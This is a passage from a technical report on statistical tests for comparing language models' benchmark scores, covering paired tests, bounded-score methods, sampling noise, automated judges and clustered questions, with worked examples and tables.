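where D̄ is the average difference. Reversing signs doesn't change ΣD², so t rises whenever D̄ rises. Both statistics put the sign patterns in the same order and give the same p-value.

Studentising the signed-rank test with a suitable standard error would correct its rejection rate in large samples. It would still be a test of whether the average of two randomly chosen differences is equally likely to be positive or negative, not whether the two models have equal average scores. In the earlier example, positive and negative averages are equally likely when A's chance of winning is 70.7 percent, but the ordinary signed-rank test still rejects about 10 percent of the time with 100 items because its variance formula assumes symmetry.

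### Rare, large losses

"In large samples" does not specify how large the sample must be. Suppose A beats B by 0.01 on 99 percent of questions and loses by 0.99 on the other 1 percent, so their averages are equal. A sample of 50 questions has a 60.5 percent chance of containing none of A's large losses. All 50 differences then favour A by the same amount, and the sign test, the signed-rank test, the t-test and the sign-flip test of the average all reject their null hypotheses. With 1,000 questions, the chance of missing every large loss is only about 0.00004, but the same problem could occur if the large losses were rarer.

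Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that if the differences have no limit on their size, any test that keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5 percent for every distribution with an average of zero has at most 5 percent power against every alternative. Such a test is no more likely to detect a real average difference than one that ignores the data and rejects at random 5 percent of the time.

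This is because we can start with any distribution in which A has a higher average and add a one-in-a-billion chance of a loss big enough to bring A's average down to B's. The null hypothesis is then true, so the test may reject it at most 5 percent of the time. But a benchmark of ordinary size will almost certainly not contain the loss, so its data will look the same as before. The test must therefore reject at most about 5 percent of the time under the original distribution too, and because the loss can be made as rare as we like, the limit is exactly 5 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the equivalent result for confidence intervals: if an interval for the average is valid for every distribution, its expected length is infinite.

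### Exact tests for bounded scores

Benchmark scores usually have a fixed range, which limits how much A can lose on any one item. If scores run from 0 to 1, the largest possible loss is 1. Losses of that size would have to occur on about 9 percent of items to cancel an average lead of 0.1 on the rest, and a sample of 100 items would almost certainly contain some.

Sign flips alone can't make use of the bounds on the scores, so an exact test has to use them in some other way. Dutz and Zhang show that no randomization test is exact for an average of zero, even when scores are bounded. This applies as soon as D has five possible values, which happens when each score is the average of two right-or-wrong answers.

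One simple method turns the graded differences back into wins and losses by keeping each item with probability equal to the size of its difference, then running the sign test on the items that remain. An item with a difference of 0.4, for example, has a 40 percent chance of being kept. In the 80 percent case, each item has a 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 chance of being a kept win for A and a 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 chance of being a kept win for B, so the remaining items behave like fair coin tosses. The same holds whenever the average of D is zero. In the 60 percent case, 200 items would typically leave 32 wins for B and 12 for A, for a p-value of about 0.004. The drawback is that another researcher with the same scores could keep different items and reach a different conclusion.

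Hoeffding's inequality involves no random choices. For differences between −1 and 1, the one-sided p-value is

p = exp(−n D̄² / 2)

This is valid at any sample size but very conservative, because it allows for the largest variance possible within the bounds. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects only if the average difference is at least 0.27 with 100 items, or 0.086 with 1,000. In the 80 percent case, the standard deviation of D is only 0.2, so a t-test with 100 items would reject at an average difference of about 0.04.

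Betting methods take account of the actual spread of the scores. To test whether A is better, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar. Before each item, the gambler picks a number λ between 0 and 1. The gambler's money is then multiplied by 1 + λD, where D is A's score minus B's on that item. If A is not better on average, no strategy can make the money grow in expectation, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The test rejects the hypothesis that A is not better if the money reaches that amount. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed this approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), and their intervals adapt to small variances and to asymmetry. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's interval is a special case for a particular way of choosing the bets.

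The gambler has to choose each bet before seeing the result. In *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, Zhu and Duchi (2026) prove that one divided by the gambler's final money is still a valid p-value if the researcher picks the best single value of λ after seeing all the data. This p-value is conservative. In large samples, a one-sided test that uses it at the 5 percent level rejects a true null hypothesis only about 0.7 percent of the time. The test needs about 75 percent more items than a one-sided t-test to reach 80 percent power.

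They also introduce a p-value that avoids this loss in large samples. Their test is for nonnegative data with an average of at most 1, so it applies to 1 + D. Let M be the largest difference in A's favour, and let g(s) be the product of 1 + sD over all the items except one with that largest difference. Then

p = ∫ g(s) ds from −1/M to 0, divided by ∫ g(s) ds from −1/M to 1

For right-or-wrong scores, this is exactly the one-sided McNemar p-value. Ties contribute a factor of 1 and drop out, and the remaining integrals give the coin-toss probabilities. It therefore extends the exact McNemar test to graded scores while still comparing averages. Zhu and Duchi call it a generalised binomial p-value and prove that it has the best possible power in large samples against small differences with finite variance. In their simulations, it was substantially more powerful than existing betting methods.

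The next table gives these methods' one-sided p-values on four sets of scores, for the claim that the model with the higher average is better.

| Test | 15 wins, 5 losses, 80 ties | Eight rubric scores, divided by 10 | 50 wins by 0.01 | 120 wins by 0.1, 80 losses by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip test of the average | 0.021 | 0.023 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.607 | 0.708 | 0.998 | 0.368 |
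| Best single bet | 0.073 | 0.161 | 0.608 | below 0.000001 |
| Generalised binomial | 0.021 | 0.175 | 0.608 | below 0.000001 |

The test with the stronger guarantee gives a p-value of 0.608 for the 50 small wins. This is the chance of seeing no large losses in 50 items if A loses by 1 just often enough to cancel its small wins. A would need 302 such wins in a row to reach significance at the 5 percent level. On the eight rubric scores, the generalised binomial p-value is more than seven times as large as the sign-flip p-value, because eight items give little evidence about whether A occasionally loses by ten marks.

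Zhu and Duchi's tests allow some dependence between items, but A's expected difference on each item must still be at most zero given the results on all the others. Independent draws from a population where the two models have equal averages meet this condition. For a two-sided test, a researcher can run the calculation in both directions and double the smaller p-value.

For graded scores on several hundred items, the sign-flip test of the average is usually the sensible choice, and a plot of the differences will show whether a few large ones dominate the average. The generalised binomial test is safer if one model might fail badly on rare questions or if there are only a few dozen items. The signed-rank test is suitable when there is good reason to expect symmetry under the null hypothesis, for example when checking that a model behaves the same on new hardware. The sign test is suitable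 for finding out which model gives the better answer more often, and it remains valid when the differences are skewed.

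## Randomness in the models' answers

Most language models pick their words partly at random, so running a benchmark again usually gives slightly different scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance. Prediction noise is variation in a score because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise is variation because someone could have drawn a different set of questions. For the paired difference D, the two variances add up to the total:

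Var(D) = data variance + prediction variance

If two models answer right-or-wrong questions separately, with solve rates s_A and s_B on each item, then

data variance = variance of (s_A − s_B) across items

prediction variance = average of s_A(1 − s_A) + s_B(1 − s_B)

Averaging several answers to each question shrinks the prediction noise. Only more questions shrink the data noise.

### How much noise comes from the answers

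Wang compared every pair of models on many benchmarks, using millions of scored answers. The most detailed data came from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times each. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Since variances are squares of standard errors, data noise typically made up less than a fifth of the total variance.

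Closely related models can have even less data noise. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same model and were tested at regular intervals on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of the standard error from randomness in the models' answers. With one answer per task, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging the scores of five successive saved versions raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

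Wang's estimates for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show how much pairing and averaging each contribute when the models solve about half the problems.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
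| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang also found that with one answer per question, the total variance, Var(D), is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. This follows if both models have the same solve rate on each item and most solve rates are close to 0 or 1, as in a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. For JEV and Luna Decisions, the two medical models from the first section, accuracies of 88 and 89 percent give a predicted variance of 0.10, and the actual variance is 0.102. The rule fails for models that are near-copies of each other, such as the two Calme variants that disagreed on 52 of 12,032 questions. Their variance is 0.004, which the rule would predict only for models that are more than 99 percent accurate.

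The split between the two kinds of noise is less predictable than the total, and it can differ between benchmarks even when models score similarly on them. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of language models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. Asking each question several times would therefore help more on the arguments than on the tables.

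### Fixed questions and sampled questions, in numbers

If each model answers each item once, the sign test is exact for the item population, as an earlier section showed, so prediction noise needs no special treatment. Answers to different items must be independent, but the two models' answers to the same item may depend on each other, for example because the models share a random seed.

The result is different for a claim about the listed questions alone. Suppose that on half of a benchmark's 100 questions, model A has a solve rate of 0.9 and model B has 0.1, and that the rates are reversed on the other half, so the models are equally accurate overall. The chance of a discordant pair on any question is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the test's standard deviation for the gap between wins and losses is √82 = 9.1. Over many reruns of the same questions, however, the actual standard deviation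 would be √(100 × 0.18) = 4.2.

An algebraic identity explains the difference:

s_A(1 − s_B) + s_B(1 − s_A) = s_A(1 − s_A) + s_B(1 − s_B) + (s_A − s_B)²

The left side is the chance of a discordant pair, which the sign test uses as the variance for each question. The first two terms on the right are prediction noise, the only noise on a fixed list of questions. The last term is never negative, so the variance the test uses is never too small. In this example, a significant result at the 5 percent level needs a gap of about 20 wins, which is nearly five true standard deviations, so false positives on the fixed list occur less than once in 10,000 evaluations. The test also has very low power to detect a real difference on those 100 questions. A researcher who cares only about those questions should sample several answers to each and base the standard error on prediction noise alone.

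The opposite mistake is more serious. If the researcher used the 4.2 for a claim about the item population, a test at the 5 percent level would reject about 36 percent of the time even though the models were equally accurate.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that several well-known benchmarks publish error bars of this narrow kind. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which ranks AI agents on command-line tasks, bases its intervals on reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's wider intervals overlap for all 16 pairs, but they also allow for differences between harnesses (the software that lets a model act as an agent), and overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal. OpenAI has warned that its own method, which resamples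 the attempts at each problem, "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

### Several answers to each question

The sign test should not treat repeated answers to the same question as separate pairs, because they are not independent. If each question is repeated ten times and A is better than B at a particular question, all ten pairs for that question tend to favour A.

Suppose the models are equally accurate over the item population and data noise is a fifth of the total variance, as it can be on MATH500. If one pair of answers has a variance of 1, the data part is 0.2 and the prediction part is 0.8. Over ten pairs of answers to the same question, the prediction parts partly cancel, so they contribute 10 × 0.8 = 8 to the variance of the sum. The data part is the same in every pair, so it contributes 10² × 0.2 = 20. The true variance is 28, but a test that treats the pairs as independent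 assumes it is 10. This raises the test's false-positive rate from 5 percent to about 24 percent. With 100 answers per question, the rate would be about 67 percent.

Kübler and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the answers never change. In the ten-item example at the start of this report, A had three wins and B had one, for a p-value of 0.625. Counting ten identical runs would give A 30 wins and ten losses, for a p-value of 0.002, even though the repeats add no information about other questions.

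Another error comes from running one model on the questions more times than the other. For example, if a single run of a model that solves each question 90 percent of the time is compared with the average of ten more runs of the same model, the single run scores 1 or 0 on each question, while the average is usually something like 0.9 or 0.8.

| Result on one question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Single run scores higher (right, and at least one of the ten is wrong) | 0.9 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 0.586 |
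| Average scores higher (single run wrong, and at least one of the ten is right) | 0.100 |
| Tie | 0.314 |

The single run wins 85 percent of the questions that are not ties. On 100 questions that is typically 59 wins to ten, and the sign test rejects overwhelmingly, even though the model is competing with itself. The signed-rank test is less badly affected but still gives a p-value below 0.001 for a typical result. The average difference is zero, so a test of the average does not have this bias. Miller's formula for the variance of the gap allows the two models to have different numbers of answers, K_A and K_B:

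Var(gap) = (data variance + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction variances for a single answer. The formula suits a test based on the average, but not one based on signs or ranks.

The safe way to use repeated answers is to collect the same number from each model, average them for each question, and run the test on the n differences between averages. Sign symmetry then holds exactly if the two models have equal solve rates on every question. If only their overall accuracies are equal, the differences can be asymmetric, as an earlier section showed, and the sign-flip test of the average difference is the better choice. A researcher who wants an exact test of equal accuracy over the population of questions can instead run the McNemar test on each model's first answer and use the other answers to describe how consistent the models are.

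When data noise is a fifth of the total variance, ten answers per question reduce the variance to 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its original value, and the standard error to a little over half. More answers can't reduce the standard error below 45 percent of its original value. Miller calculates the benefit for a benchmark of 198 questions. If we set the data variance to 1/12 instead of Miller's 1/9, for the reason given in the first section, data noise is again a fifth of the total, and going from one answer per question to ten reduces the gap that the benchmark can detect 80 percent of the time from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

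New questions are a better use of the same money if they are available. For a fixed total of T = nK answers, the variance of the average gap is

(K × data variance + prediction variance) / T

which is smallest when K is 1. Messing's experiment with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fits this. A design that asked every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that spent the same number of calls mostly on new questions and, once those ran out, on different wordings of the prompt.

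Averaging repeated answers to each question leaves some prediction noise in the averages, so anyone using them to estimate the data noise has to remove it. With five answers per question and the same proportions as before, the averaged differences have a variance of 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36, which overstates the data variance by 80 percent. In a real comparison on MATH500, Wang found an error of about 70 percent. Because adding questions does not reduce this error, the correction is to subtract 1/K of the estimated prediction variance, where K is the number of answers per question.

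### Lower temperatures and majority votes

Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to make a comparison more precise, even though doing so removes most of the variation between runs. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer it finds more likely, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half.

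| How the model answers | Data variance | Prediction variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature, one answer | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Normal temperature, average of ten | 1/12 | 1/60 | 1/10 |
| Temperature zero | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The total noise for one answer is the same at both temperatures, but at temperature zero all of it is data noise, which repeating the questions cannot reduce. Wang found a similar shift in real paired comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang reports an exception for models that write out their reasoning before answering.

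Lowering the temperature can also change accuracy. If the solve rates in Miller's example ran from 1/3 to 1, average accuracy would rise from 67 percent to 75 percent at temperature zero. The sign test would still be valid, but it would compare the models at temperature zero, while most people use them at other settings. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, Miller suggests using the probability of the correct option as the score, which removes the prediction noise without changing the model's behaviour. These scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so the test should be based on the average.

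Majority voting, in which a model answers several times and submits its most common answer, changes the comparison more than a lower temperature does. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly, while B always answers the same 60 percent of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. With one answer per question, they are equally accurate. With the majority of 11 answers, A's accuracy rises to 75 percent and B's stays at 60. Each model still has one right-or-wrong score per question, so the McNemar test remains exact, but its null hypothesis is now that the two models are equally accurate with voting.

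Voting can also hide a difference between models. Wang imagines two models that solve every true-or-false question 60 and 61 percent of the time. Enough repeated answers would show a significant difference between their solve rates, but with enough votes, both models score 100 percent. With only one answer each on 100 questions, the gap would be hard to detect because its standard error is 7 points. With a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, a model that solves every problem one time in ten will eventually solve them all, while one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others stays at 50 percent. Before choosing a test, a researcher has to decide whether people will use single answers, majority votes or checked answers.

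### Has a cheaper version become worse?

Even at temperature zero, a model's scores can change between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests processed in the same batch. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word. The AI company Thinking Machines reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial services give varying answers at temperature zero.

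This makes it hard to tell whether a method for running a model more cheaply has damaged it. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon studied the problem with Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They counted the questions that only the original model got right as losses and those that only the modified model got right as gains. They then ran an exact McNemar test on the counts, one-sided because they were looking only for damage.

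First they made four changes that should have had no effect: repeating the same command, using different software, using one processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of the scores flipped from right to wrong or the reverse, but none of the changes produced a significant loss. They then tested versions that store numbers less precisely. The table shows three of the first four changes and three of these versions.

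| Change | Losses | Gains | Scores that flipped | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| One processor instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.4% | 0.56 |
| Older processors | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 8-bit model (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8-bit working memory (KV-FP8) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.000017 |
| 4-bit weights (w4a16) | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | below 0.000001 |

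The 8-bit model and the version with 8-bit working memory flipped almost the same share of scores. The 8-bit model's flips were split evenly between gains and losses, while 54 percent of the other version's flips were losses. The number of flips is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become worse. An earlier rule of thumb that treats a 5 percent flip rate as a warning would have flagged both versions, and another that ignores accuracy losses of up to 2 points would have accepted both.

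The 8-bit working memory lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. This drop is about 4.2 standard errors in a paired analysis, but only 1.8 in an analysis that treats the two runs as independent.

The averages don't show how much the results differ between benchmarks. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same command, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, where a model writes out a full solution, and four of the six benchmarks had no flips. MATH and MMLU-Pro also account for 187 of the 199 net losses from the 8-bit working memory. The result is strong evidence of damage on this mixture of questions, but a user whose work resembles one of the other benchmarks might see little change.

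To catch damage confined to one benchmark, Kübler and colleagues added two tests to the pooled one. One uses the largest drop relative to its standard error, and the other combines the separate p-values. They flag a model if any of the three tests rejects at the 5 percent level. They acknowledge that this rule guarantees only a false-positive rate of at most 15 percent, although the actual rate is usually lower because the tests overlap.

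They also propose saving money by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. In ten runs at a temperature of 0.3, the original model was either always right or always wrong on 5,604 of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. A reduced set, a little over half the original size, kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by the 8-bit working memory. This is a sensible way to screen many versions, but leaving out questions that the original model always solves can hide the damage the test is supposed to find, because a new version can only do worse on those questions.

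### Comparing a model with itself

Comparing two runs of the same unchanged model tests the whole procedure. If both runs use the same settings and sample each answer separately, their labels are interchangeable, so sign symmetry holds without any assumption about the questions. A test at the 5 percent level should then reject at most 5 percent of the time.

The check works even with a biased judge. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) explains that the expected difference in score between two samples from one model is zero for any judge, because the judge's bias affects both samples equally. Over 220 prompts, the average difference was −0.05 points on the judge's scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

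A single comparison like this can't measure a false-positive rate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, repeated the check with 40 combinations of models and settings on each of three sets of safety questions. The 95 percent intervals excluded zero in two, one and none of the 40 cases, or three of 120 in total. At a 5 percent error rate, six would be expected, and three is within the range of chance. With 120 comparisons, the uncertainty in the measured rate is about 2 percentage points, so the check would easily detect an error rate of 24 percent but could not distinguish 5 percent from 7.

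Kübler and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 24 times on each question of a science test and a mathematics competition, then repeated the whole procedure. A sign-flip test comparing the two sets of averages for each question gave a one-sided p-value of 0.76. When they limited the length of text the model could work with, its accuracy fell by 7 points and the p-value was 0.00001, the smallest possible with their 100,000 random sign flips.

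The check would catch the mistake of comparing one run with the average of ten, a bug in the handling of ties, or a failure that affects many answers in one run. But it would miss the pooling error. Two runs of one model have equal solve rates on every question, so there is no data noise, and ten pairs of answers to the same question behave like independent coin tosses. The sign test would therefore reject at the correct rate in the check, but 24 percent of the time in a comparison of two different models.

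The two runs also have to differ in every way that the runs in the real comparison do, apart from the model. Kaplan found that scores for the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. If the two models being compared run on different servers, two runs on a single server will understate the noise.

### Answers that go wrong together

All the calculations so far assume that a model answers each question separately. Problems in running an evaluation can break this assumption. Suppose two runs of the same model on 200 questions differ on eight of them, four in each direction. During the second run, a server failure wipes out 12 answers that would otherwise have matched the first run, 11 of them correct. The lost answers are marked wrong, so the split becomes 15 to 4, with a p-value of 0.019. The test treats the 11 lost correct answers as separate pieces of evidence, although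 a single failure caused them all.

A very small p-value does not rule this out. When Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of the larger Llama-3.3 70B, accuracy fell from 57 to 18 percent, with 9,383 losses and 1,380 gains. A spot check with different software showed a much smaller drop, and they suspect a bug in the program that ran the model. The p-value was effectively zero, which was strong evidence that this setup performed worse, but not that the 4-bit weights were the cause.

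Researchers can reduce the risk by recording failed requests and repeating them under a rule fixed in advance and applied to both models. If both models run on the same system, researchers can also send the two requests for each question close together and in random order, so that a failure is likely to affect both models or to affect either one with equal probability. If users will experience the same failures, it may be right to count them as wrong answers, but then the evaluation should cover many separate periods.

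Shared batches are probably a smaller problem. The rounding changes could in principle affect several answers together, but losses and gains were close to balanced in the harmless reruns by Kübler and colleagues.

A single automated judge is a more serious problem, because its errors can favour one model throughout the benchmark. If the judge gives longer answers higher scores and A writes longer answers than B, the differences shift towards A on every question. The sign test may still be exact for the hypothesis that this judge is equally likely to prefer either model, but it is not exact for the hypothesis that people are equally likely to prefer either. A larger benchmark makes a false result about people's preferences more likely.

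Messing found that differences between three judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance of the average score on 141 responses from a safety benchmark, and that judges disagreeing about particular responses accounted for another 17 percent. In this study and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small. If the standard error of the gap between two equally good models were too small by the same proportion, a test at the 5 percent level would find a significant difference 36 to 56 percent of the time.

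That probably overstates the problem for paired comparisons. A judge that is equally harsh to both models lowers both scores, and the harshness cancels in D. The judge's preference for one model over the other remains, and Messing's analysis does not measure it separately. Messing's results from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, are closer to a paired comparison. With one judge and one prompt, 95 percent intervals had reasonable coverage for 100 matches, but for 2,000 matches they contained the target only 78 percent of the time. The target was the average over three judges and five prompts, so the result shows disagreement among judges, not necessarily error compared with human opinion.

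Researchers often justify using an automated judge by showing that it agrees with people on a sample of answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that such agreement is not enough. For ratings on a short scale, the risk of false positives was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, usually described as almost perfect. A judge can rank answers much as people do and still have a small, consistent bias, which a test on many items will detect as a difference between the models.

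Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human ratings of a random sample of items to correct the judge's scores. Suppose the judge gives A an average lead of 0.30 points over 500 questions. On 50 randomly chosen questions, the judge gives A a lead of 0.35, while people give it a lead of 0.10. The judge overstated A's lead by 0.25 on those 50, so the corrected estimate for the whole benchmark is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. The standard error has to include the uncertainty in the correction, and is often much larger as a result. Arawjo's software also adjusts how much weight to give the judge and provides a corrected version of the signed-rank test.

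In Arawjo's simulations, the corrected tests kept their false-positive rates close to 5 percent even when several kinds of bias occurred together, as long as the human-rated items were a random sample. The tests are approximate, however, and the software requires at least 15 human ratings. The software also can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs, so a researcher with a fallible judge and several answers per question has no ready-made test that handles both.

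## Questions that are related to each other

The reading-comprehension benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. If model A misreads a passage that model B reads correctly, B may win several of the questions about it, and the sign test will treat those wins as independent. A cluster is a group of items whose paired differences are correlated, such as the questions about one passage. Clusters also arise when a benchmark includes one question in several languages, fills one template with different names and numbers, or takes many programming tasks from one code repository. Repeated answers to a single item also form a cluster, so it is safer to average them before testing.

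### Correlation in the paired difference

Suppose a cluster has m items, the paired difference D has variance v on each of them, and r is the correlation between the differences on any two. The variance of the cluster's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rv:

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)r)

Independent items would give mv. The remaining factor is the design effect:

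design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

If the clusters are independent and equal in size, clustering multiplies the variance of the average difference over the whole benchmark by the same factor. With a design effect of 4, a thousand items give about as much information as 250 independent ones.

In a large cluster, a tiny correlation matters. A correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of 1.04 for clusters of five and 9.6 for clusters of 859. If cluster sizes vary, m should be the sum of the squared sizes divided by the number of items, which can be much larger than the average size. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 software tasks from 12 repositories, an average of 42 each. Nearly half the tasks come from one repository, Django, so on average a task shares its repository with more than 100 others.

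The correlation that matters is in D, not in each model's scores. Suppose a benchmark has many mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and the models answer each version separately. In the first row of the table, both models do badly on the same problems. In the second, each model does well on the problems the other does badly on. The two models are equally accurate overall in both rows.

| Solve rates on each half of the problems | Correlation of one model's scores | Design effect for one model | Correlation of D | Design effect for D |
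|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.9 and 0.1; B: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 6.8 | 0 | 1 |
| A: 0.9 and 0.1; B: 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.64 | 6.8 | 0.78 | 8.0 |

In the first row, each model's score is far less certain than it would be with about 2,500 independent items, but the sign test is still exact because the shared difficulty cancels in D. In the second row, the test treats the differences as independent, which understates the variance by a factor of eight. The value r is the share of D's variance that comes from the gap between the models varying across clusters.

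### How far the false-positive rate rises

Suppose two models disagree on 100 items, which fall into 20 groups of five, and the same model always wins all five items in a group. If the models are equally good, each group is one fair coin toss. The exact sign test at the 5 percent level thinks it has 100 tosses and rejects when the split is 61 to 39 or wider. Wins come in fives, so this happens when one model wins at least 13 of the 20 groups. The probability is

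2 × 137,980 / 1,048,576 = 0.26

The test therefore rejects a true null hypothesis 26 percent of the time. The chi-square and mid-p versions also reject at 60 to 40, which takes only 12 groups, so their false-positive rate is 50 percent.

On a large benchmark with many clusters, a test that ignores clustering rejects when a normal variable is more than 1.96/√(design effect) from zero.

| Design effect | False-positive rate of a 5 percent test |
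|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 11% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 54% |

Adding more clusters of the same kind does not help, because the design effect stays the same.

Joseph Gastwirth and Herman Rubin studied the effect of dependence on the sign, signed-rank and t-tests in 1971. Dependence affects some of these tests more than others. If two normally distributed differences have correlation r, their signs have correlation (2/π) arcsin r, which is smaller than r. Their signed ranks have correlation (6/π) arcsin(r/2), which is almost as large as r. For clusters of five, the large-sample false-positive rates at the 5 percent level are as follows.

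| Correlation of D | Sign test | Signed-rank test | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 36% | 36% |

The sign test is the least affected of the three, but all of them are affected. Being distribution-free does not prevent this, because the term refers to the shape of the differences' distribution, not their independence. Negative correlation has the opposite effect and makes all three tests reject too rarely. This happens, for example, if every passage comes with one question that suits A and one that suits B, because the wins then balance out within passages.

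### Evidence from single models

The best-known measurements come from Miller, who compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related questions, using scores from Anthropic's models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect (ratio squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 1.88 | 3.5 |
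| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 1.2 |

If D had the same design effects, a 5 percent test would have false-positive rates of about 52, 30 and 7.5 percent. But these ratios are for a single model's score, and part of the correlation behind them is shared difficulty, which pairing removes. On MGSM, for example, the design effect implies a correlation of about 0.28 between a model's scores on two translations of a problem, and much of that may be because some problems are harder than others in every language. The ratios therefore show that the effect of clustering can be large on these benchmarks, but not how large it is in a comparison. Miller gives a formula for the clustered standard error of a paired difference, but the paper's only worked results use invented models.

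In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) looked for relationships between questions on four benchmarks, using eight to 14 models on each. They listed which models got each question right, then measured how similar the lists were. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled each model's results among the questions, which kept its average score the same. The real lists formed much tighter groups than the shuffled ones on three of the four benchmarks.

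This is weaker evidence of clustering than it looks, because shuffling each model's results separately also removes any difficulty the models share. If some questions are hard for every model, those questions will have similar lists even when they are unrelated, so the test would show "correlation" on any benchmark where pairing is useful.

Ailem and colleagues also reweighted the questions. Schemes based on groups of similar questions moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking. With 100,000 sets of random weights, a model's score could change by up to 10 percent, and the top two models on ANLI, a test of logical inference, swapped places about half the time. However, these random weights are a form of bootstrap that treats the questions as independent. Even if the questions were independent, the highest and lowest of 100,000 such scores on roughly 1,000 right-or-wrong questions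 would typically be about 10 points apart.

On ANLI, questions had similar results when people had given similar explanations for why a model failed, such as an inability to add, but questions with similar wording did not tend to have similar results. So some clusters may not be visible in a benchmark's text, and a researcher who groups questions by topic could miss them.

### Fourteen subjects in MMLU-Pro

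Kotawala directly measured the correlation in D for the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in MMLU-Pro's top ten, treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. The last two columns give the number of questions needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of the observed size.

| Ranks | Gap (points) | Correlation of D | Design effect | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed with clustering |
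|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.0004 | 1.37 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | −0.0003 | 1.00 | 778 | 778 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 1.19 | 34,092 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.0067 | 6.74 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.012 | 11.5 | 2.7 million | 31 million |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | −0.0002 | 1.00 | 4,628 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.0010 | 1.88 | 13,086 | 24,632 |
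| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 0.0029 | 3.52 | 314,370 | 1.1 million |

Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if it requires more than MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. Clustering raises the number of unresolved gaps from four to six.

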